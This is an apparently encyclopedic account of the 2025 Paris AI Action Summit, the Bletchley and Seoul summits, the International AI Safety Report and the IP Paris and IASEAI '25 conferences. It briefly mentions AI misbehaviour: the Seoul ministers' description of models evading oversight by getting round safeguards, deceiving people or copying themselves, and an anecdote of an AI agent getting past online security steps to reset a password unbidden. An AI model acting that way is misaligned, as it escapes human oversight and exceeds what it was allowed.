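# The AI, Science and Society conference and IASEAI '25 before the Paris AI Action Summit of 2025

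## The summits before Paris and the week of February 2025

France hosted the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. Those two dealt mainly with severe risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The Paris summit covered a much wider range of subjects, and people who work on AI safety have since argued over whether it abandoned the purpose of the series.

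On 6 and 7 February, days before leaders arrived for the summit, two large AI conferences took place in the Paris region. The Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a group of engineering schools, held "AI, Science and Society" in Palaiseau as the summit's official scientific days. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new organisation, held its first conference, IASEAI '25, at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

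### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee suggested a global meeting in London in 2018, before ChatGPT existed. In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same month they met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June, so some of the companies whose models the delegates would discuss had also asked for the meeting. Sunak's team wanted China to attend, despite objections from hawks in the Conservative Party, because the team thought an agreement without China would mean far less.

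On the first day, China joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in agreeing the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They thought such harm could come from people misusing a model on purpose or from developers failing to keep it in line with human intent. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based policies at home, with better testing tools and more openness from developers. The declaration was not legally binding, and each country remained free to choose its own approach to regulation.

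The second day produced more tangible results. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), a number of countries and frontier AI companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Participants also backed a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Britain presented its AI Safety Institute, the first government body set up to test advanced models and study their risks. Ritchie and colleagues put its funding at £100 million, well above that of its American counterpart, created at about the same time. Other governments followed. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo written shortly before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues counted nine countries, including France, in the resulting network of institutes and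 similar bodies, along with the European AI Office.

The delegates put off the harder proposals. Some had suggested turning the companies' voluntary promises into law. Others wanted governments to presume a model dangerous until its developer had shown it to be safe, or to begin testing during training. The UK government noted that participants would return to these ideas at "forthcoming AI Safety Summits" in South Korea and France, so in November 2023 the British hosts still expected the French meeting to be called a safety summit.

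Participants at Bletchley disagreed, though, over which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to pursue present harms such as bias, crime and election interference as energetically as frontier risks. The declaration includes a paragraph on fairness, privacy and human rights. The broader agenda that France later argued for already had supporters at Bletchley.

### Seoul, May 2024

At the second summit, six months later, companies and states each made a set of commitments due by the French summit.

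Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI. The document archive AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without countermeasures, explains those countermeasures, and checks how close the model has come to a threshold. If nothing can bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework along these lines by the summit in France.

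The commitments' weak point is that each company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

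The companies followed through only in part. The British institute organised a conference on the frameworks as part of the official run-up to Paris, and the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* describes them as laudable but only a first step. (The institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the summit closed.) According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, four more companies joined after Seoul, and twelve companies had published such policies by the time of the count. The British government was still adding names to the list on 7 February 2025, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

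The states made a looser commitment. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work on thresholds of their own. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might give real help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit.

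The ministers at Seoul set an ambition to develop proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but they did not promise to adopt thresholds or say what the summit should do with the proposals. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the Seoul summit, the UK government made the stronger claim that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers' own wording is the better guide to what Seoul left Paris to do. China took part in the talks but is not on the list of signatories.

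Discussion at the Seoul summit had also begun to extend beyond safety. In their statement, the ministers gave safety, innovation and inclusivity a section each, and wrote about small firms' access to computing resources, data centres' energy use, and the gap between rich and poor countries. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a separate text, which is available in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

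### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the Paris summit opened. An interim version had been prepared for the Seoul summit. The report was modelled on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists summarise the evidence and leave decisions to governments.

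Bengio chaired the report. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, puts the team at 96 experts, while the British government puts it at 100. Academics wrote the report, and a panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advised them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official page for the publication, states that neither industry nor governments influenced the content. That claim calls for some caution because Britain commissioned the work and its safety institute housed the secretariat, although the writers made the final decisions on reviewers' comments.

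The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. It sorts the risks into three groups. Malicious use includes cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from bias and unreliable answers to loss of control over an advanced system. Systemic risks come from wide adoption and include disruption of the labour market, loss of privacy and damage to the environment. The report thus already covered work and the environment, two of the subjects that France made central to its summit.

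The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the future of general-purpose AI as "remarkably uncertain", and its experts still disagree on questions large and small. They agree that the technology already causes harm, for instance through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. They treat mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of human control as possible worst cases, which depend on how fast capabilities grow and on what governments and developers do. All existing methods for reducing the risks have limitations. The report makes no policy recommendations.

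In the UK government's announcement, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, praised the report and described safety as "a crucial foundation for building trust and fostering adoption". This fits the French approach to the summit, in which safety was chiefly a condition for getting people to use AI. The report's second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), keeps the same three groups of risks.

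### How France recast the series

British officials were already using the new name, "AI Action Summit", in May 2024, more than eight months before the event, so it cannot have been a concession to the later change of government in Washington.

President Emmanuel Macron put a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, in charge of the preparations. Bouverot holds a doctorate in AI and had previously run the mobile phone industry's trade association and co-chaired France's national commission on AI. She wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, which the organisers issued in advance, that the summit was to be inclusive and practical and to "demystify" AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". India co-chaired the summit. Five envoys under Bouverot each led a workstream.

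| Workstream | Envoy | What the organisers planned |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | A global platform for shared data, open models and other common resources |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | A network of observatories to track AI's effects on jobs |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Wider adoption, respect for copyright, a more sustainable model of AI |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Technical tools and common standards for safety and security |
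| Global governance of AI | Henri Verdier | A shared framework that brings in countries outside the existing initiatives |

More than 700 people from governments, companies, universities and non-governmental organisations joined the working groups, which met from the summer of 2024. The organisers' main argument for this breadth was that many countries had no say in international initiatives on AI. By their count, only seven countries took part in all the major ones, and 119 took part in none.

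Poupard's workstream now handled safety. In describing it, the organisers credited Bletchley with starting a scientific consensus and said the time had come for technical solutions and common standards. They promised work on cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use and the manipulation of information, and they planned to "take stock" of the promises companies had already made. They did not mention two subjects from Seoul, thresholds for states and models that evade human oversight. Ministers had singled out misuse and loss of control as severe risks nine months earlier, and of these the plan kept only misuse.

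Commentators noticed before the summit that trust had become less prominent. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Action* said the theme continued the discussions of Bletchley and Seoul but was "no longer the central pillar". Velasco and colleagues, a group of about thirty that included Bengio and staff of Google DeepMind, argued against the wider scope. They said that the G7, the OECD and the United Nations already dealt with AI in general, while no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems. A summit about everything would also draw in many more companies and could get tangled in old disputes such as the regulation of social media. They conceded that a summit about danger alone might look too negative and neglect what AI could do for people. They therefore proposed a core track on advanced AI for the countries and companies that build it, and a broader track on the public interest,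 for which they took the French summit as a precedent. Their disagreement with France was mainly about whether this summit could take on subjects such as jobs and culture and still get anything done about frontier models, and less about whether those subjects matter.

The Paris summit was also several times larger than the one at Bletchley. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Caroli says Bletchley was capped at 100 people, while the British chair gave a figure of about 150 representatives. Caroli thought the crowd in Paris made consensus much harder to reach but suited another French aim, attracting investment. The press kit supports this, with several pages on French start-ups, research institutes and cheap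 nuclear electricity for data centres.

### From 6 to 11 February

The summit itself took two days, but the organisers built an "AI Action Week" around it. The calendar in the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) opens with the IP Paris conference on Thursday 6 and Friday 7 February. Cultural events on the weekend of 8 and 9 February were open to the public and covered art made with AI and the copyright disputes around it. The Global Partnership on AI, an older intergovernmental initiative, was also due to meet on the Sunday and agree a plan for the year.

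On Monday 10 February the Grand Palais opened with a forum for governments, companies, researchers, artists and civil society. Visitors could see 50 "AI for good" projects. The Paris Peace Forum's *The Summit* says the Forum's staff chose them from 770 submissions. Macron planned to host a dinner that evening at the Élysée Palace for fellow leaders and a few prominent figures in AI. On Tuesday heads of state and government held their plenary session, and 61 countries and regional blocs signed the closing text, the Paris Statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The same day, investors and companies had a Business Day at Station F, a large start-up campus. Other meetings that day covered democracy and the environment, and the programme included a cybersecurity exercise for 250 to 300 specialists.

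The summit was also surrounded by side events, some official and some not. Their number is usually given as about a hundred, but sources count different sets of events. The French Foreign Ministry announced more than 100 side events for 11 February alone, and separately counted about 100 preparatory events around the world in the preceding months. CSIS reported around 100 side events over about ten days, including both government and independent ones.

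Neither the press kit nor the ministry's calendar includes IASEAI '25, although it met on the same two days as the official scientific conference. The omission proves little by itself, because the summit's organisers kept a longer list of side events on its website. But someone who read only the headline programme would have missed the conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

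Caroli's impression was that industry and investors came to Paris to do business while everyone else seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit". Some of the side events dealt with frontier AI, particularly loss of human control, which was missing from the trust workstream's plan. Bengio seemed to be at all of them. Many of the companies that had signed at Seoul had published their safety frameworks by then, but none presented one at the summit itself. They showed new products there instead. This is one well-placed observer's account, and it gives no figure for how many of the hundred events related to safety.

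## What the organisers' records show

In a 2025 News Tank interview, *IA : « Conséquences incroyables sur l’économie, la société, l’humanité »*, Thierry Coulhon, the president of IP Paris, said that the Élysée and the summit's general secretariat had suggested that the institute host a scientific meeting, which became the AI, Science and Society conference. The suggestion suited the institute, which was already planning an event to launch its Hi! PARIS Cluster, a new research and training programme that builds on its existing AI centre, Hi! PARIS. Coulhon knew the Élysée well, having advised Macron on education and research from 2017 to 2020. The OECD lent a building for IASEAI '25, the first conference of a new nonprofit.

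| | IP Paris conference | IASEAI '25 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | OECD, for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI |
| Place | École Polytechnique, Palaiseau | OECD headquarters, La Muette, Paris |
| Status within the summit | Official scientific days | Outside the headline programme |
| Chairs | Michael Jordan and Eric Moulines | Stuart Russell, as president of the association |
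| Admission | Online registration, closed early | Free, with a livestream |
| Size | 94 speakers, more than 3,800 participants | Ten keynote speakers, plus those in the specialised tracks |
| Sessions | Plenaries, roundtables, and symposiums on methods and applications | Plenaries, and tracks on safety problems and global coordination |
| Stated aim | Bring AI researchers together with natural and social scientists, and prepare the summit's discussions | Discuss the latest developments in AI safety and ethics |
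| Output | A recap and recordings | A ten-point call to action and recordings |

### Two days in Palaiseau

Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at both the University of California, Berkeley and the French institute Inria, chaired the IP Paris conference with Eric Moulines of École Polytechnique. The conference website, IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, lists a scientific committee of ten. Seven, including both chairs, belonged to one of France's nine AI clusters, the regional research groupings at the centre of the national AI strategy. Coulhon had expected grumbling from other French institutions and opened the committee to all of them from the start. The committee was assembled to unite French research centres, which probably helps explain why it planned a conference about research.

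The conference's first title was "Science for AI, AI for Science". The organisers soon found this scope too narrow and added AI's effects on society, but Coulhon insisted that economists and political scientists, too, would speak as scientists. He told News Tank that the conference would keep out of the summit's geopolitical discussions.

The January press release, IP Paris' *Conférence internationale « IA, Science and Society »* (2025), calls the conference the summit's scientific part, and the website calls it a "key part". But the OECD, which ran a session there, called it a satellite event. The government supported the conference. Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot opened it and three ministers came. According to ELLIS (2025), a European network of machine-learning researchers, several of its fellows, including Yann LeCun of Meta, had joined a dinner with Macron the evening before. IP Paris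 also hoped the event would strengthen France's standing in AI research, an aim close to the summit's own goal of attracting investment.

IP Paris' recap, *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), lists 94 speakers, 12 plenary sessions, 9 keynotes, 7 symposiums, 9 roundtables and more than 3,800 participants. These figures give a fair idea of scale but are not exact. Coulhon had spoken of about thirty speakers and more than 4,000 expected participants, and said that IP Paris had to stop taking registrations. The published programme has eight symposiums, and ELLIS mentions another, on the sciences and humanities, that is not among them.

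The programme on IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society* site lists eight symposiums. Four dealt with methods: generative AI, foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), large language models, and the mathematics of machine learning. Three dealt with sustainability, health and education, and the eighth was "The road to trustworthy AI".

At that symposium, "trustworthy" mostly meant fair, private and lawful. École Polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025) recounts an example from Jean-Michel Loubes of Inria, in which an algorithm suggested jobs from short biographies. When the researchers changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones, it suggested nurse instead of surgeon. Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems talked about self-fulfilling predictions. YouTube recommends videos based on how long it estimates a user will watch them, but users tend to click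 on whatever comes first, so the estimate looks better than it is. Aymeric Dieuleveut explained federated learning, which trains a shared model while each user's data stays on their own device. A research director from the defence ministry's AI agency described the duties that the EU's AI Act places on companies that build or buy AI systems. The school's account does not mention severe risks from frontier models.

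### The safety report and the thresholds session

Frontier risks came up in Palaiseau on the second day. Bengio seems to have joined the programme fairly late. ENSAE Paris' invitation of 8 January, *Inscrivez-vous pour participer à la conférence "AI, SCIENCE AND SOCIETY" !* (2025), doesn't include him in its partial list of confirmed speakers, but the press release later that month does. He was one of five plenary speakers on the afternoon of 7 February. ELLIS describes a plenary and roundtable on the International AI Safety Report in which Bengio and Nuria Oliver, director of ELLIS's Alicante unit, presented the findings. Alfonso Mateos Vicente, a master's student at École Polytechnique, wrote that Bengio based his talk on the report and went through its three groups of risks. The Chinese outlet 科技世代千高原 republished the student's account in *人工智能行动峰会巴黎理工分会场*.

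IP Paris left all of this out of its English recap, which it published on the day the summit opened. The recap covers thirteen speakers from the sessions and quotes all four who shared that afternoon's plenary programme with Bengio, but it doesn't mention Bengio or the report. The word "safety" appears once, in a quotation from the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen, who says that "we must go beyond mere AI safety".

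It would be a mistake to read too much into the recap's omission of Bengio, since it also omits two other plenary speakers, Eric Xing and Asuman Özdağlar, and the organisers had given Bengio the main stage. The host school's article, École Polytechnique (2025), does not mention him either, but it is dated 6 February, the day before he spoke. Still, the recap was the institute's message to the summit about what its scientists had discussed, and whoever wrote it did not think the governments' own scientific report on AI risk belonged there.

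The session closest to the Seoul agenda was an official side event on risk thresholds for frontier AI, which the OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute held on campus from ten to noon that morning. IP Paris did not mention it in the press release that announced two other guest sessions, one on a planned United Nations scientific panel and one on software that manages workers.

The agenda in OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* begins with introductions by Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, and Agnès Delaborde, who chaired the safety working group in the summit's trust workstream. Delaborde's presence suggests that people inside the French preparations were still working on thresholds for states, although the summit's organisers had left them out of their published plan for that workstream. One panel discussed whether thresholds are useful, with speakers from the EU AI Office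 and from nuclear and aviation safety. On a second panel, staff of Google DeepMind, Meta and the British institute discussed how to set them.

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of the session, compares frontier AI with aviation, where the American regulator limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a number for frontier AI, because the systems are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to count, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds.

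In practice, developers set capability thresholds, which they can check by testing a model. Most cover the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. Some participants saw a consensus forming, and others warned of groupthink. Participants also pointed out that any threshold rests on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and that expressing it as a precise probability can hide that judgement. The summary ends with open questions, including what should happen once a model crosses a threshold. At Seoul, ministers had hoped to develop proposals for the Paris summit, but the OECD does not report any.

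### IASEAI '25 at the OECD

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is an independent nonprofit. *The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, a page by its partner Purdue University, gives the association's mission as ensuring that AI systems operate safely and ethically, to the benefit of all humanity. The association wants to promote research and shape policy. Its president is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI*. Russell and Jordan, who led the two conferences of 6 and 7 February, both teach at Berkeley.

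The OECD advertised the conference as free and streamed it on both days. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, was among the speakers. The official guests at Palaiseau came mainly from the French state, while those at La Muette included the heads of international bodies.

ICT4Peace, which took part, names ten keynote speakers. Several spoke about the most advanced systems. Bengio discussed autonomous agents, Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind the path to AGI, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute red lines. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, asked what it means for an AI to understand something. The economist Joseph Stiglitz spoke on economic risk, the journalist Maria Ressa on the media, the researcher Kate Crawford on the environment, Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face on ethics, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, on global governance. Russell gave the closing statement.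 France had argued for a broader summit partly on the grounds that AI raises problems other than loss of control, and judging by these topics, the organisers of the safety conference agreed.

The specialised tracks fitted the association's name more closely. They covered safety engineering, manipulation, global coordination, the control of real systems, alignment (getting an AI to pursue what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). One session dealt with social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Speakers discussed how developers might use it to decide whose values an AI should follow.

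At the end of its conference, the association issued a ten-point call to action. *IASEAI '25* (2025), written by a representative of the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy who attended, describes it as a list of priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry leaders, timed for the summit. IP Paris reported no joint statement or recommendations from its own conference, but wrote that the event had "laid the groundwork" for the summit's discussions. The association could be expected to make demands because it was founded to shape policy, while IP Paris could not easily do so after promising to keep out of the summit's politics. However, the Center for AI Policy representative wrote that the association's conference had mainly gathered people already committed to AI safety, and that they needed to bring sceptics of regulation into the debate.

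### What the two had in common

Of the speakers named in these accounts, only Bengio appeared at both conferences. Both covered economics, with Philippe Aghion and Erik Brynjolfsson at Palaiseau and Stiglitz at La Muette, and both had a speaker on AI's environmental impact. They differed more in their specialised sessions, which IP Paris arranged by method and field of use and IASEAI largely by safety problem.

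These choices are good evidence of what each organiser thought important, but poor evidence of what people argued on stage. For instance, Mateos Vicente reports that Ece Kamar told the Palaiseau audience about an AI agent that got through online security steps to reset a password, which nobody had designed it to do. A reader could not have predicted this story from the symposium titles.

The OECD was the only institution with a part in both events. It hosted IASEAI '25 at its headquarters, ran two sessions at Palaiseau, and put the week's events on one calendar. On 7 February, during IASEAI '25, it also launched a reporting system at its headquarters for companies that follow the G7's code of conduct on advanced AI. The OECD's role did not make the two organisers partners, and IP Paris does not mention IASEAI in its press release, programme or recap.

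### The smaller safety events

Bengio continued to present the report elsewhere. On Thursday 6 February he was at the École normale supérieure in central Paris, according to The Sun Malaysia's *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. The following Tuesday he was at an evening roundtable on how to evaluate AI. Between those dates, several smaller meetings discussed questions that the Bletchley and Seoul summits had left open.

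Most of these events were about cooperation between countries. AI Safety Connect, an invitation-only event on Sunday 9 February, ran from early afternoon until half past ten at night. The OECD listed panels on international cooperation, coordination among safety institutes and safety at the leading AI companies. A catalogue of AI safety tools, compiled under the leadership of the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government, was also launched there. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, held an informal discussion in the reception rooms of the Hôtel des Arts et Métiers. John McDermid, in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025), recalls the discussion as wide-ranging and as further evidence for his existing view that countries need to work together on safety. McDermid is a safety engineer at the University of York and had contributed to the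 International AI Safety Report.

Speakers at a workshop on the national safety institutes were more critical. Alistair Knott, a computer scientist from Victoria University of Wellington, took notes there and at several other events. He reports in *What happened at the Paris AI Summit* that people from the American and French institutes spoke, and that speakers called the summit "a wasted opportunity". They wanted more time for the safety report. They also thought AI companies should have presented their safety procedures for outsiders to criticise, which would have been a natural use of the frameworks promised at Seoul. Knott counted about ten institutes, which had not settled how to work with one another or whether to treat the big companies as friends or adversaries.

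China's new safety body held its own event. Knott calls the body the "China AI Development & Safety Organisation" and describes it as the country's AI safety institute. The organisers invited Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who both argued for closer cooperation between China and the United States. The Turing Award winner Andrew Yao spoke about studying and reducing hazards, and suggested more AI scholarships for students from developing countries. Yi Zeng, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, thought the UN could coordinate international efforts. Another speaker explained Chinese AI law and said parts of it borrow from the EU's AI Act. China had not signed the Seoul ministers' statement, so it matters that its researchers discussed hazards in Paris with foreign critics of the AI race. Knott does not mention any agreement in his short notes.

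The last two events, both on Tuesday 11 February, were more technical. The OECD held a half-day programme at its headquarters with the AI Standards Hub, a UN human rights project on technology companies, and SaferAI, which works on risk management. OECD's *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* describes the programme as a combination of three official side events. Participants discussed risk management for advanced AI, common standards and responsible business conduct. The AI Standards Hub ran its session from 4:40 to 6 pm, with a moderator from the Alan Turing Institute.

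Before that session ended, the think tank Renaissance Numérique opened its own roundtable elsewhere in Paris with Microsoft, the business association Impact AI and the law firm August Debouzy. Its invitation, *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, proposed drawing lessons from other dangerous industries, much as the thresholds session had four days earlier. According to Renaissance Numérique's summary (2025), Bengio presented the safety report.

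AI Safety Connect, the OECD half-day and the evaluation roundtable all admitted people by invitation only. Members of the public could hear about frontier risks much more easily on 6 and 7 February than while the leaders were in Paris.

### What the organisers did next

IP Paris marked the anniversary with an afternoon at the Collège de France on 9 February 2026, shortly before the next summit in the series, in New Delhi. The programme in IP Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026) is much smaller than the 2025 one, almost entirely French, and has no session devoted to safety. Together with Université PSL and the business school HEC Paris, the institute invited six researchers from French institutions to speak, and presented the event as a look at how French research shapes standards for "innovative and responsible AI". The afternoon ended with an hour-long roundtable on governance, which Bouverot introduced.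 The panel included Clara Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI.

Russell's association made its conference annual. On 20 February 2026 he spoke in New Delhi, where AI Safety Connect was meeting again. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records him telling the audience about the second conference, which was still to come in Paris. For that conference, IASEAI '26, the association moved from the OECD to UNESCO House. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended.

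## What speakers argued and what attendees reported

People who attended the two conferences of 6 and 7 February, or watched them online, described a sharper disagreement than the programmes suggest. It was mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The best-known speakers at Palaiseau doubted that anyone was close to building AGI, while many speakers at La Muette didn't want it built until someone knew how to control it.

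### Is AGI near, and is it dangerous?

In late 2024 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, suggested that AGI could come as early as 2026, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, put it within "a few thousand days". Michael Jordan told the IP Paris conference that the companies' whole project was "nonsense", according to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, the fullest published account of the talks there. He said the companies wanted to take all of humanity's knowledge for free, spend billions or trillions of dollars turning it into a super-AGI, and save humanity with it.

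Jordan's main reason was that no machine could know enough about a person to run their life well. What people want depends on their situation now, their situation tomorrow, and their dealings with others. Jordan also thought that current models are unreliable because they have a poor grasp of what it means to know something. And people achieve much together, through culture, communication and markets, so Jordan thought a single brilliant machine was the wrong goal. Five months later, in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) made the same case and added that the usual view treats technology's social consequences as an afterthought.

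But Jordan also said that AGI "will happen someday, I don't say it won't", according to an AFP report published in Dawn as *Scientists' conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025). So Jordan was predicting that AGI is not close and also judging it a poor goal. Fast progress could prove the prediction wrong without showing that AGI is a good goal.

Yann LeCun of Meta argued that developers would never reach human intelligence by training machines on text alone, because a young child takes in more data through sight than the largest language models learn from. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, each carrying roughly one byte a second, so a child who is awake for twelve hours a day takes in about 126 trillion bytes by the age of four. LeCun said machines would have to learn how the world works from their senses, as babies do, and would also need lasting memory and the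 ability to plan.

The comparison is striking, but I would not lean on it in a forecast.

What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, so a byte from the eye usually carries less new information than a byte of text. LeCun's claim was also limited to text, and developers were already training models on images by then.

LeCun also objected that a model which predicts one word after another is prone to "exponential divergence". If each word had an independent 1% chance of sending an answer off course, a 100-word answer would stay on course only 37% of the time. This assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. He wanted researchers to abandon reinforcement learning too, the trial-and-error training behind OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and told the students in the hall, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" He blamed the opposite view on people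 with financial interests. HEC Paris pointed out that Meta also had a financial interest, since it was betting on smart glasses that capture what their wearer sees.

Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems showed cases in which OpenAI's models misread patterns and gave distorted answers. He called language models "cultural learners" that learn from stories and tell them. He considered this a huge achievement already, but "far from AGI". He argued that the models lack understanding, intention and any notion of truth, and that researchers need to build in knowledge of cause and effect.

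Geoffrey Hinton, speaking by video link to IASEAI '25 on the same day, argued that language models do understand. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, Hinton compared words to flexible Lego blocks that change shape to fit their neighbours. A model works out a sentence's meaning by adjusting the words to one another, without storing the sentence, and Hinton thinks the brain does much the same. To critics who call the models autocomplete, Hinton replied that human memory also reconstructs events, sometimes wrongly, while keeping the gist. On this account, the errors Schölkopf showed do not prove a lack of understanding, because people make similar ones.

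Hinton was frightened by how fast machines can share what they learn. People pass on knowledge in small pieces, whereas copies of a digital model can exchange trillions of bits at once. "It's no competition," Hinton said. If intelligence mostly consists of learning and sharing knowledge, this is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people eventually, though it doesn't show when. Jordan would dispute that view of intelligence.

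Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that AGI was not far away. According to Knott, the computer scientist who took notes at several of the week's events, Tegmark argued that the danger comes from competence, and that an AI need not be conscious or evil to end humanity's control of its future. He argued that nobody knows how to control AGI and nobody needs it, because "tool AI" built for particular purposes can deliver the benefits people want, such as better healthcare. Three months earlier, in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he had called AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He told the Paris audience that a race between China and the United States would be a "suicide race", and that each country therefore had a selfish reason to restrict AGI at home and then to cooperate abroad.

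Stuart Russell would let developers go ahead if they could prove their systems safe, while Tegmark wanted them to leave AGI alone. Nobody could offer such a proof in 2025, so both positions would have stopped the companies. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* reports that Russell opened the event with two possible futures, one with safe and ethical AI and one with no AI, and warned that humanity was pursuing a third. He compared the situation to putting the whole human race on an aeroplane that must stay in the air forever, with no safety standards.

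IP Paris reported "intense debate" about AGI at its own conference, followed by a consensus that AGI does not exist yet and may never exist as classically defined. Few people at either venue would have disputed that AGI does not exist yet. The claim that it may never exist goes further than Jordan, who expected AGI to arrive one day, and is hard to reconcile with Yoshua Bengio's presence on the programme. At La Muette, Bengio said that trying ChatGPT had persuaded him that AI could spiral out of control without strict limits.

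### What should governments regulate?

Jordan told the audience at Palaiseau that governments should regulate systems of people and software "at the level of their equilibria" rather than at the level of algorithms. An equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only their own choice. Companies and users adjust to any new rule, so a regulator has to work out how they will all behave once they have adjusted.

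McDermid, the safety engineer from York, recalls that Jordan's example was privacy, which people will partly give up in return for something useful. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) had already modeled such a trade. In the model, a user gives data to online platforms in exchange for services, and the platforms can sell the data to a buyer such as an advertiser. A platform may first add random noise to the data, which protects the user but makes the data worth less.

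Suppose two platforms each earn 3 euros from serving a user, which costs the first platform 2 euros and the second 4. The first makes a profit without selling data, but the second must earn at least 1 euro from data sales or close. If the government bans data sales, the second platform closes and the user loses its service. A ban is ideal only when every platform can cover its costs without selling data, because the user then keeps all the services and loses no privacy. Fallah and colleagues found that in a mixed market, users do better if the government requires a minimum amount of noise. They do better still if it bans sales by the low-cost platforms and requires noise from the others. As more platforms enter, the data buyer gains but the user may not.

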